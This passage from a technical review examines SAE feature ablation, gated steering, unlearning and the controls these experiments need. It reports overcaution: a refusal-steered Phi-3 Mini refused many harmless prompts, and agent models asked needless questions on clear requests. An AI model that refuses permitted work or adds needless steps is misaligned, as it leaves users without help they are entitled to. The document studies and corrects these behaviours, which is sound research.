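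The last column of the table shows how often a word's rank, read with the logit lens at the edited layer, stayed within twice its earlier value. The figures are high for Llama Scope, and the researchers conclude that its features are locally redundant, meaning that other features make up for the removed one. But the final logit still fell in nearly every Llama layer, and by more than in most Gemma layers, so a stable rank at the edited layer doesn't mean the output is unaffected. The researchers also ran Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, so the difference from Gemma Scope could be due to the models rather than the SAEs.

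Comparisons within one model are more convincing. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, both Gemma Scope and a BatchTopK SAE have a feature for the "al" in "et al." Ablating the Gemma Scope feature lowers the logit of "al" by 0.38, while ablating the BatchTopK feature lowers it by 2.72. The effect can also depend on how many features the SAE allows to be active per token. In layer 1 of the same model, the average drop was 0.152 logits with a TopK SAE that allows 25 active features and 0.036 with one that allows 100. When fewer features can be active, each has to represent more of the model's activity. Three JumpReLU SAEs with different numbers of active features showed no such trend, so the pattern doesn't hold for all SAEs. But the size of a single-feature effect evidently depends on both the model and how the SAE divides up its activity.

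### Three predictions about ungrammatical sentences

So far the prediction has been that one score should fall. A stricter test requires several predictions to hold at once. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* tests whether models have features that detect grammatical errors and make the sentence less probable. It uses the BLiMP pairs, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena, on four layers in each of six models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5 9B.

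In every layer they ranked features by how much more active they were on the ungrammatical sentences, then ablated the top ones together, 15 at a time in GPT-2. The results therefore concern sets of features. If a set really detects errors, ablating it should do three things in the same layer, each judged against the effect of ablating a random set of the same size:

1. Make ungrammatical sentences more probable.
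2. Leave grammatical sentences nearly unchanged. The average change in log-probability is below 0.05 and does not differ significantly from that of the random set.
3. Affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Six models and 13 phenomena make 78 combinations. Adding up the published counts gives this result:

| Prediction | Average as predicted in at least one layer | Statistical test passed too |
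|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 59 |
| 2 | 19 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| All three in the same layer | 4 | 1 |

Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 illustrates the usual failure. Ablating the set in layer 10 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.23, while ablating random sets slightly lowered both. The features were making sentences in general less probable. Testing only ungrammatical sentences would have suggested success. The prediction for grammatical sentences still mostly failed when only the top feature was ablated, so the size of the sets does not fully explain the failure.

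With many sentence pairs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the test is stricter than its wording suggests. For irregular word forms in GPT-2, ablation changed the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.016 and the random set changed it by 0.029, which counts as a failure of the second prediction. A fairer test would fix in advance how large a difference matters and check whether the real difference is smaller.

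The third prediction requires the ungrammatical sentence to have a higher log-probability than the grammatical one, on average, after the ablation. It can therefore fail even when the ablation shifts the model's preference in the expected direction. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this cat", "these cats"), ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by only 0.05, as predicted. The third prediction still failed, because the model continued to prefer the grammatical sentence by 0.52.

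Comparing only the changes in probability, ungrammatical sentences gained more than grammatical ones in 12 of the 13 phenomena in GPT-2. These figures somewhat overstate how well the predictions held, because they come from the layer where the most predictions held for each phenomenon. The results suggest that the features respond to errors to some extent, but that most of their influence on probability has little to do with errors.

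### How massive activations mislead a ranking

A model could also choose the right verb by tracking whether the subject is singular or plural, without detecting errors. Delisle and Tan looked for features that do this and found that the usual way of ranking features by importance hid them.

The cause is massive activations, which occur in many language models. At a few tokens, often the first in the text, a few activation values are far larger than the rest. These values depend little on the text's content. Later attention heads direct much of their attention to these tokens, possibly because a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the massive activations put 70 to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction.

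SAEs often build that direction out of features that partly cancel one another, and two such features are enough to show why removing one does so much damage. Suppose the activity is *a* times the dominant direction **v**, and two features have the directions

$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is at right angles to **v**. If both have an activation of *a*/(2 cos θ), their **u** parts cancel and the sum is exactly *a***v**. Now remove one of them. The other's **u** part has nothing to cancel it, and the squared error becomes

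$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}$$

At an angle of 80 degrees, removing one feature leaves an error of about 8.3*a*², over eight times the *a*² left by removing both. An ablation ranking would put both features near the top, although neither represents anything on its own.

Delisle and Tan checked that this happens in real models. They took the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage and removed only the part of each that was orthogonal to the dominant direction. In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, this alone reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage. Massive activations also make an SAE look more accurate than it is. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

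They propose two corrections. The first removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the output afterwards. The second keeps the existing SAE and drops from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which excludes 0.7 to 3.9% of active features. In GPT-2, ablating a top-50 feature increased the model's prediction loss by an average of 0.097 before the second correction and 0.013 after it. Most of the apparent importance at the top of the old ranking had come from broken cancellations.

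### Changing the subject or the distractor

Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts to test whether the corrected rankings find more useful features. They combined ten templates with 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, using each noun in the singular and plural. A distractor is a noun that comes before the verb but does not determine its form. In "The key near the cabinet", for example, changing "key" to "keys" should change the verb from "is" to "are", but changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should not.

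The intervention was a paired difference patch, applied first using the features' values from the prompt with the other subject, then using their values from the prompt with the other distractor. An edit succeeded only if the first patch switched the model's preferred verb and the second did not. A feature that responded to any plural noun might fail this test by switching the verb both times.

They took features from the top 50 of each ranking, choosing the ones that moved the margin most on separate sentences with different templates and words. With a single feature, the success rates were:

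| Model | Usual ranking | Aligned features dropped | SAE retrained without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

Massive activations distort the ranking in four models. In three of them, there were no successes before the correction and some after it. Results for Gemma 2 2B, whose ranking was already sound, did not change. The best features from random sets of 50 did not succeed in any model.

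Using five features instead of one raised the rate only from 31.8% to 31.9% for Pythia-1.4B and from 64.5% to 64.8% for Gemma 2 2B. This is some of the clearest evidence that a single feature can control a behaviour, because the edit stays within the natural difference between two prompts and changes the model's answer. The result also depends heavily on the model.

Success depends heavily on the strength of the edit. With five features, halving the patch reduced success to below 1% in every model. Doubling it raised success to 79% in Gemma 2 2B and 49% in GPT-2, but also pushed the features beyond their values in either prompt. All-or-nothing measures typically change this sharply, and the average shift in the margin would be a better measure of how much the feature contributes.

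In a further experiment, Delisle and Tan added the name task, ran the models on SAE reconstructions, and kept only pairs where the unedited model answered both prompts correctly. With five features chosen from a ranking that excluded the aligned ones, GPT-2 switched its verb in 34% of the agreement pairs but its name in only 12% of the name pairs. In the other models, the name rate was at most about 3%. As in Munigety's experiment, one likely reason is that a single feature for grammatical number can serve every sentence, while five name features can cover only a few names.

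### A large effect from an ordinary neuron

A large effect from one feature does not by itself confirm that the SAE has found a real component of the model, because units that no SAE produced can have large effects too. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, intervened on ordinary neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Neurons are the individual units inside the model's own layers, and most of them respond to many unrelated things.

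The two prompts were "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with "San Francisco" in place of "Dallas". The experimenter ranked the neurons by how much their activation differed between the prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the margin between "Sacramento" and "Austin". Copying the San Francisco values of the top neurons in layer 19 into the Dallas prompt raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7. The probability of "Sacramento" rose from 0.07% to 15.4%, and the margin in favour of "Austin" shrank from 6.15 to 0.43, which was not quite enough to change the answer.

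The project's summary attributes the whole 5.7-logit effect to one neuron, but the detailed account describes patching several neurons at more than one token. Neuron 270 accounted for roughly 70 to 80% of the effect estimated from gradients. If the real effect divides the same way, that neuron contributed about 4 to 4.6 logits. Its share is uncertain because the gradient estimate of the total was too high, at 7.7 logits.

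Even 4 logits is six times the average effect of a name feature in GPT-2, although logits in different models are not strictly comparable. The selection method helps to explain the size of the effect, because multiplying a difference in activation by a gradient picks out the units with the most influence on this particular margin. Most of the effect also came from the last token, where a late layer feeds almost directly into the answer. The same search would probably find influential units under many ways of dividing up the model's activity. To show that an SAE feature is special, an experimenter would have to select the best neurons in the same way on the same prompts, and find that the feature outperforms them on new prompts.

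## Experiments that compare gated with ungated interventions

An ablation acts only where the feature is active, so the ablations described so far could not show what a gate contributes. To measure this, an experimenter has to repeat the same edit without the gate or with a different gate.

Gates differ in the signal they use and in how much text each gating decision covers. The signal can be the activation of the feature that the experimenter edits, or something separate, such as the activation of a second feature or the output of a probe. A token-level gate can open at one token and close at the next, whereas a prompt-level gate is set once and applies the edit throughout the prompt or not at all.

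The choice of gating signal matters for claims about a single feature. A gate on the feature's own activation uses no information beyond that feature, but a gate on another signal adds information that may explain the result's precision.

### Always-on clamping and gates on a feature's own activation

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They had the model refuse to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and collected the features that fired during the refusal. They kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently when clamped, and set its activation to 10 or 12 at every token, with no gate.

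| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model refused more unsafe prompts, but it also refused many harmless ones and did far worse on unrelated tests. The model never refused a test question, so the lower scores reflect worse answers. A system prompt about safety raised refusals of unsafe prompts only to 69.5%, but it lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

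O'Brien and colleagues did not test a gated version of their intervention. Gating it on the feature's own activation would probably have removed much of the benefit along with the damage. They found the feature in the text of a refusal, so it may activate only after the model has started refusing, which is too late to help. A gate meant to trigger an absent behaviour usually has to depend on a different signal. Khoriaty and colleagues, for example, apply their refusal clamp when hazardous-biology features activate.

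Removing knowledge is easier to gate because the relevant features are already active where the experimenter wants to intervene. Farrell and colleagues used this in their token-level gated clamp, which had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero was ineffective. Clamping individual features removed some of the biology knowledge with few side effects in other subjects. Clamping several at once removed knowledge of more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Since the clamp changes nothing when the features are inactive, the side effects must come from some of them firing on harmless text.

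### Gating the whole prompt

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, tried to reduce these side effects with a prompt-level gate. They choose a set of features, typically 10 to 20, that are much more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. For each prompt they compute

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires}}{\text{number of tokens in the prompt}}$$

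The gate pools the activations of the chosen features over the whole prompt into a single value, ρ. If ρ is above a threshold, the intervention clamps all of these features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it makes no edit. Because of the pooling, one stray activation no longer triggers an edit.

They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using only questions that the unaltered model always answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

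| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level gate of Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning (RMU) | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Prompt-level gate | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The general scores are nearly equal because Muhamed and colleagues report the settings that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the general score. The two gated methods differ by about one general question out of 305. The prompt-level gate's advantage appears in the biology column, because an intervention with fewer side effects can be made stronger within that limit.

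Some of that advantage comes from better features. With a token-level gate, the new features lowered biology accuracy by about 8% more on average than the features chosen by Farrell and colleagues' method. Muhamed and colleagues therefore compared the two gates using the same features. With the token-level gate, strong clamping removed the biology knowledge but lowered the general score. With the prompt-level gate, the general score stayed above 99% and the biology score fell as much or more.

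The two methods in this comparison also differ in more than the gate. The token-level method clamps a feature only where it fires, while the prompt-level method clamps every chosen feature at every token of a flagged prompt, even where the feature is inactive. In a 50-token prompt with 20 features, that means 1,000 clamped values instead of perhaps a few dozen. A third version could clamp only active features in flagged prompts. It would make the same edits as the token-level method on those prompts and none on the others, so any difference between those two methods' scores would come from the prompt-level gate alone.

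### The same direction with different gates

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) isolate the gate's effect more carefully. They build one steering direction from ten SAE features and add it at a fixed strength while the model writes, varying only which tokens are steered. Every gate has the same limit on the fraction of generated tokens it may steer, so no gate can do better by steering more often. They test the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trying to reduce toxic language or to add fear or sadness.

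Their simplest gate reads how far the model's activity already points in the wanted direction. For a steering direction **v** and a strength α, it opens at token *t* when

$$\operatorname{sign}(\alpha)\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_t \le \tau$$

Reducing toxicity uses a negative α, so the gate opens where the toxic direction is strong, much like a gate on a feature's own activation. Adding fear uses a positive α, so the same rule opens the gate where the fear direction is weak. A second version also uses recent tokens, so it steers more often after a run of tokens that lack the wanted direction.

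At every budget, both gates changed the model's behaviour more than choosing tokens at random or choosing tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times as large. The gates' effects became more similar as the budget grew, since they all then steered mostly the same tokens.

They also preserved the quality of the text. The next table shows results from Gemma answering ordinary instructions while Eshraghi and colleagues steered it away from toxicity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and higher values here indicate less fluent writing. The last column shows how often GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

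| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Most uncertain half | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Half chosen by the current token | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half chosen by current and recent tokens | 23.9 | 56.2% |

The benefit of also gating on recent tokens is less certain. In a separate test on toxic prompts, again with half the tokens steered, steering randomly chosen tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, gating on the current token lowered it by 0.21, and gating on both current and recent tokens lowered it by 0.24. The difference between the two gates, 0.03, is little more than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02 for each.

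The matched budget is also flawed because it equalises the number of edited tokens but not the size of the edits. After each steering step, Eshraghi and colleagues limit the activity's position along **v** to between 0 and 40. On Gemma, the toxicity edit subtracts 35. Ignoring a further rescaling step, a token whose activity is at 50 moves to 15, a shift of 35. A token at 5 would move to −30, but the limit puts it at 0, a shift of only 5. The toxicity gate selects tokens with high positions, so it produces larger edits than random selection does. The upper limit can have a similar effect when steering adds an emotion.

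This probably doesn't explain the whole result. On Llama, the edits that add an emotion are only 2.5 or 3 units, so the upper limit should rarely matter, yet the gates ranked the same way. The better fluency is also hard to attribute to larger edits. The experiment is good evidence that it matters where an edit happens. Because every gate used the same direction, the experiment can't show how much the choice of direction matters.

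### A gate that never fully closes

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, use a prompt-level gate that scales the edit instead of switching it on or off. They want LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, to abstain when a question has no valid answer. Their edit strengthens three features associated with abstaining and weakens three associated with answering, at every token of the prompt. The gate reads *u*, the average activation of the abstention features at the last token, and multiplies the edit by

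$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u-\tau)/T}}$$

They set τ halfway between the average readings for abstaining and answering, and set *T* to a quarter of the distance between the two averages. A prompt with the average abstention reading is therefore 2*T* above the threshold and gets 88% of the edit, while one with the average answering reading gets 12%. Unlike a hard gate, this one does not guarantee that any prompt stays unchanged.

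On the UNK-VQA benchmark, the method raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 35.2 to 38.7. So even with the gate, the edit made the model abstain too often on questions it could have answered.

Hasanov and colleagues tried the intervention with and without the gate on validation data and chose the gate for every final configuration. They do not report a score with the gate off, so it is unclear how much the gate helped. Replacing the chosen features with random ones reduced the harmonic mean to 35.6, which suggests that the choice of features matters. However, they do not say whether the gate still used the original abstention features in that test. If it used the random features too, the lower score could come from a worse gate, a worse direction or both.

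### The same gate with different directions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, kept the gate fixed and changed the direction. Their main experiments use directions found without an SAE, but the results are relevant to how much of a gated edit's success should be attributed to the feature.

The experiments used language models acting as simple agents. The model sees a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace with three items. It must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request comes as a minimal pair with identical wording but different items, so the request is clear in one version and ambiguous in the other. Even when the request was clear, Qwen2.5-3B asked a question 84% of the time and Gemma 2 2B did so 90% of the time.

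Zavattari and colleagues trained two linear probes on the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. One predicts whether the model will ask a question, and the other whether the request is ambiguous. The gate opens only when the probes indicate that the request is clear and that the model is about to ask anyway. The edit then changes the activity at that one token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - \mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$$

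This has the same form as clamping a feature, but uses the activity's position along **d** instead of the feature activation. The target *c* comes from prompts on which the model acted without asking. In the main version, **d** is the direction that the asking probe uses, called the behaviour direction.

This worked well on Qwen. In three runs of 200 new requests, failures per run fell from 86–95 to 16–24, while the model stopped asking only 2 to 4 of about 93 legitimate questions. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the results slightly worse.

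They also sent two control directions through the same gate. One was random. The other, the style direction, was the difference between the model's average activity when a system prompt told it always to ask and when one told it never to ask. Neither control had an effect on Qwen. On Gemma, however, the style direction did better than the behaviour direction, reducing a simulated supervisor's workload by 89% rather than 63%. The style and behaviour directions overlap considerably on Gemma, with a cosine of about 0.5, but are nearly at right angles on Qwen.

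The exact gap between 89% and 63% is uncertain. The simulated supervisor watches a random selection of requests, and its workload includes both watching and correcting. In one of the Qwen runs, changing only the supervisor's random seed produced reductions ranging from 45% to 95%. Zavattari and colleagues also had only one set of Gemma data.

A test without the supervisor supports the ranking. It used 76 clear requests that Gemma had answered with a needless question, and moved the activity along each direction to a position typical of the opposite behaviour. The style direction switched all 76 from asking to acting, the behaviour direction switched 9, and the random direction switched none. A larger edit along the behaviour direction switched 83%. Zavattari and colleagues did not record how far each edit moved the activity, so the style direction's advantage may come partly from a larger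 shift.

### Why the gate may deserve the credit

The style direction separates a model told to ask questions from a model told not to, and has no obvious connection to ambiguity. Applying it to every request would presumably suppress useful questions as well as needless ones. With the gate, it appears to target only needless questions, because the gate usually stays closed on ambiguous requests. This protects useful questions whatever direction the edit uses. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from the gate, and that the best direction depends on the model.

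Moving the model's activity along the ambiguity probe's direction hardly affected whether the model asked a question. It removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on Gemma. The same probe is half of the gate, so it helps determine which requests the edit changes. A signal can therefore make an intervention on a behaviour selective even if it has no detectable influence on that behaviour.

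A gated clamp on an SAE feature could look like a precise control for needless questions even if the model doesn't normally use the feature when choosing whether to ask. This would happen if the feature fires only on clear requests and a large clamp on it happens to suppress questions.

The gate alone is not enough, since the random direction had no effect on Qwen even when the gate was open. The direction must also influence the choice between asking and acting. The style direction is a demanding control because it comes from instructions about asking and is arguably a behaviour direction itself.

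Zavattari and colleagues report no comparison with the gate forced open, which would show how specific each direction is. If the style direction removed useful questions on ambiguous requests and the behaviour direction did not, the behaviour direction would have some specificity of its own. If both removed them, the specificity would come entirely from the gate. One related result suggests the second outcome. When they trained the correction into a narrow band of Gemma's layers, with no gate, the model acted without asking on all 100 ambiguous requests. This is weak evidence, because changing the weights is a different kind of edit.

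They also tried to separate the two directions with an SAE at the same layer of Gemma. They clamped four groups of features on 78 clear requests that had led to needless questions:

| Features clamped | Replies switched from asking to acting |
|---|---|
| Linked to the behaviour direction only | 0 |
| Linked to the style direction only | 0 |
| Linked to both | 4 |
| Ten best predictors of asking | 7 |

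Only the last result differs significantly from zero. These numbers are small, but the behaviour direction switched only 9 of 76 replies with a comparable target, so the SAE features are not clearly worse. The features linked only to behaviour include some labelled as detecting choices and unclear things. These sound relevant to asking a question, but clamping them had no effect. The shared features include ones for the words that begin each kind of reply. All four tests changed groups of features, so none shows that a single feature controls the choice.

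### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the gate opens on prompts that the experimenter wants to leave alone, and if it is too high, the gate misses prompts that need the edit. Lowering the threshold cannot recover cases in which the feature does not activate at all, for example because of absorption.

Muhamed and colleagues set their threshold using harmless text. At the 95th percentile, the gate opens on about 5% of the texts used to set it. With higher thresholds, the gate missed more hazardous questions, while thresholds below the 90th percentile reduced general knowledge more. The best threshold also depends on the topic and the features. When they chose features by their labels alone, the best threshold for ρ was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity.

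A gate based on a share of tokens can also miss a target when unrelated text surrounds it. If the chosen features fire on 24 tokens of a 40-token question, ρ is 60%. Adding 960 tokens on which they do not fire lowers ρ to 2.4%, and the gate closes. A token-level gate avoids this but reacts to every stray activation.

Muhamed and colleagues state a theorem that a threshold on ρ catches as many targets as possible for a given rate of mistaken interventions, provided that ρ tends to be higher on targets. This condition is too weak to guarantee the result. Suppose that low, middle and high values of ρ occur on 60%, 10% and 30% of harmless prompts, and on 10%, 50% and 40% of targets. A gate that opened only on middle values would catch half the targets and open on 10% of harmless prompts. A threshold with the same rate of mistaken interventions could open the gate on only a third of the prompts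 with high values, catching about 13% of targets. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that targets become steadily more likely, relative to harmless prompts, as ρ increases. This may well be true in practice, and an experimenter can check it by plotting both distributions.

The right threshold also depends on how common targets are. If a gate opens on 90% of targets and 5% of other prompts, about 95% of its interventions are correct in a test set of minimal pairs, where half the prompts are targets. If only 1 in 100 prompts is a target, about 15% are correct, because in 10,000 prompts the gate opens on 90 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other prompts.

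The two errors may not be equally serious either. With the gated edit, the number of ambiguous requests on which Qwen acted without asking rose from 5–8 to 8–11 out of about 100. Each such action adds as much to the supervisor's workload as a needless question, although Zavattari and colleagues consider it the more serious error. For anyone who agrees, a stricter gate would be better than the one that minimises the workload.

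In a gated paired test, changing the threshold can change the apparent strength of a feature. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on half the prompts and 8 on the rest, and ablation lowers the margin by 0.1 logits per unit of activation. With a threshold of 0, the average effect is 0.5 logits. With a threshold of 5, it is 0.8 logits on the prompts where the gate opens, but 0.4 over all prompts. The experimenter should therefore repeat the measurement at several thresholds.

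## Controls for direction, strength and general damage

A gated edit may open on the right prompts and change the answer, and the feature may still not be the reason. The edit also moves the model's activity a certain distance, in a direction the model may react to for unrelated reasons, and sometimes far enough to spoil the text. Each of these explanations needs its own control:

| Other possible cause of the change | Control that exposes it |
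|---|---|
| Any edit of that size at those tokens | Random directions, with the same tokens and sizes |
| Any direction the model itself uses | Decoder directions of other features |
| A strength the feature never reaches naturally | The same edit at several strengths |
| General damage | Lexical diversity and unrelated tasks |
| A push towards one answer word | Reversed questions or relabelled answers |

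### Keeping the gate and swapping the direction

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, kept the place and size of an edit fixed and changed only its direction. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. Then they tried to stop the models from reproducing these details by editing a single SAE feature. Three models, three layers and four kinds of detail gave 36 cases. In each case they chose the feature whose edit most reduced the log-probability of the correct details for ten patients, and tested it on 50 others.

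The edit subtracts twice the feature's contribution, where ablation would subtract it once:

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t - 2 f_t\,\mathbf{d}$$

Like an ablation, it acts only where the feature is active. The control edit is

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t - 2 f_t\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\,\mathbf{r}$$

where **r** is a random direction of length 1 that stays the same at every token. Both edits change the same tokens by the same distance. For four of the cases, Lee and colleagues also replaced **r** with the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, rescaled to length 1.

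Steering with a random direction and steering with another feature's decoder direction test different things. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4,096). The model's activations vary mostly within a much smaller part of that space, and the SAE's decoder directions lie largely in that part because training fits them to the activations. A random direction therefore shifts the activations to values they rarely take, which might have little effect on later layers or disrupt them badly. Later layers are more likely to respond normally to another decoder direction, so that control shows whether the chosen feature has more effect than other features would at the same tokens and strength.

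This table gives the change in the log-probability of the patient's name:

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Random directions, average | Other decoder directions, average | Decoder directions with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
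| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

Only the first row is a clear success. At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had more than twice the effect of a random direction, but most other decoder directions had a larger effect than the chosen feature, which is why an experimenter needs both controls. In Gemma, nearly any direction suppressed names better than the chosen feature.

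Judged by log-probability alone, the edit worked in 17 of the 36 cases. Lee and colleagues also required the correct details to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and both effects to be at least five times as large as those of random directions. Only one case passed, names in layer 16 of Llama. The fivefold requirement is strict, and many of the other 35 cases failed because the edit did little. It is fairer to look only at the 17 apparent successes, and in 8 of those, random directions lowered the log-probability more than the chosen feature did.

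Lee and colleagues describe two ways the method fails. One is the Gemma pattern, where random directions have a larger effect than the feature. The other is that the search picks the same feature for names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, which happened in three of the nine combinations of model and layer. None of those cases passed. The shared feature in layer 8 of Llama was about equally active on all four kinds of detail, yet editing it lowered the log-probability of names by 4.57 and of the others by about 1.96. They argue that a generic marker of personal details would not have such uneven effects. But names may be easier to disrupt. In layer 20 of Gemma, random directions also lowered the log-probability of names most, by 7.52, compared with 1.65 to 3.58 for the others.

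Lee and colleagues also tested three of the edits on general ability, using 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. The successful Llama edit changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, while the Qwen and Gemma edits in the table lowered it by 12 to 34 points. Qwen's score on a medical exam fell from 57% to 23.5%, about the level expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma features must therefore fire on ordinary exam questions, so these questions are active non-target prompts. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the paper does not report how often the feature fired on the questions.

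In a follow-up, they picked features by how often they fire just before a personal detail, ablated them, and reported that 146 of 150 were indistinguishable from a random direction. This test could miss substantial effects, because it counted two edits as indistinguishable if the effect remaining after one was between half and twice the effect remaining after the other. For example, if ablating a feature removes 40% of an effect, 60% remains, while a random edit that does nothing leaves 100%. The ratio is 0.6, so the feature would count as indistinguishable from random.

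### Choosing fair random directions

A single random direction is a poor baseline because it can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome, labelled "social", by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. Testing many random directions shows which kinds of effect are common. *Many Are My Names* used 50 per layer, scaled to the peak activations of real features. Between 5 and 10% of them changed the tone of the output, making it "melancholic" or "soft", for example, but none made the model adopt its assistant persona, as some features did. This weakens claims that a feature controls tone more than claims that it controls the persona.

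Edits of equal length can also disrupt a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match directions by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. For a small edit of strength *c* along a direction **v**, it is approximately

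$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,\mathbf{v}^{\top} F\,\mathbf{v}$$

where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two directions of equal length can give very different values of **v**ᵀ*F***v**. Matching on length asks which direction does more over the same distance, and matching on divergence asks which does more for the same side effects. A gated paired test could report both.

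Controls can also resemble the tested direction too closely. Luo and colleagues built a steering vector to reduce a model's tendency to agree with the user by averaging the differences between paired examples. They made control vectors by randomly reversing some of the pairs. With side effects matched, the original vector beat all 320 random directions, but 4 of 320 reversed-pair controls beat it. Those four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the original, so they were nearly copies of it. The same could happen with decoder directions, because an SAE often has several features for similar things. If another feature matches the effect of the chosen one, the cosine between their decoder directions helps show whether the effect is general or the two features are near-duplicates.

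### The same feature at different strengths

In Lee and colleagues' Qwen case, the chosen feature did better than random directions when the edit subtracted one or two times the feature's contribution, but worse at three times or more. An experiment at only one strength would not have shown this reversal.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check a feature's label in just one cell of a larger grid. The rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions, and the columns are positive and negative strengths. Unlike Lee and colleagues' edit, their steering is ungated and adds the direction at every token of the prompt and answer.

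Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was highly active in answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered it while asking the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. The table reports lexical diversity, the number of distinct words in an answer divided by its total number of words, relative to unsteered answers.

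| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken by standard rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Lexical diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Both strengthening and weakening the feature made disclaimers rarer. If the feature simply controlled disclaimers, strengthening it should have produced more of them, or at least no fewer. Someone who tested only −1000 would have seen disclaimers almost vanish and concluded that the label was correct.

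At +500, a contemplative voice replaced many of the disclaimers, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only one part of what the direction does. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 avoided repeated five-word phrases and had reasonably varied wording, compared with 89 without steering. At +1000, the model repeated itself so much that the absence of disclaimers means little.

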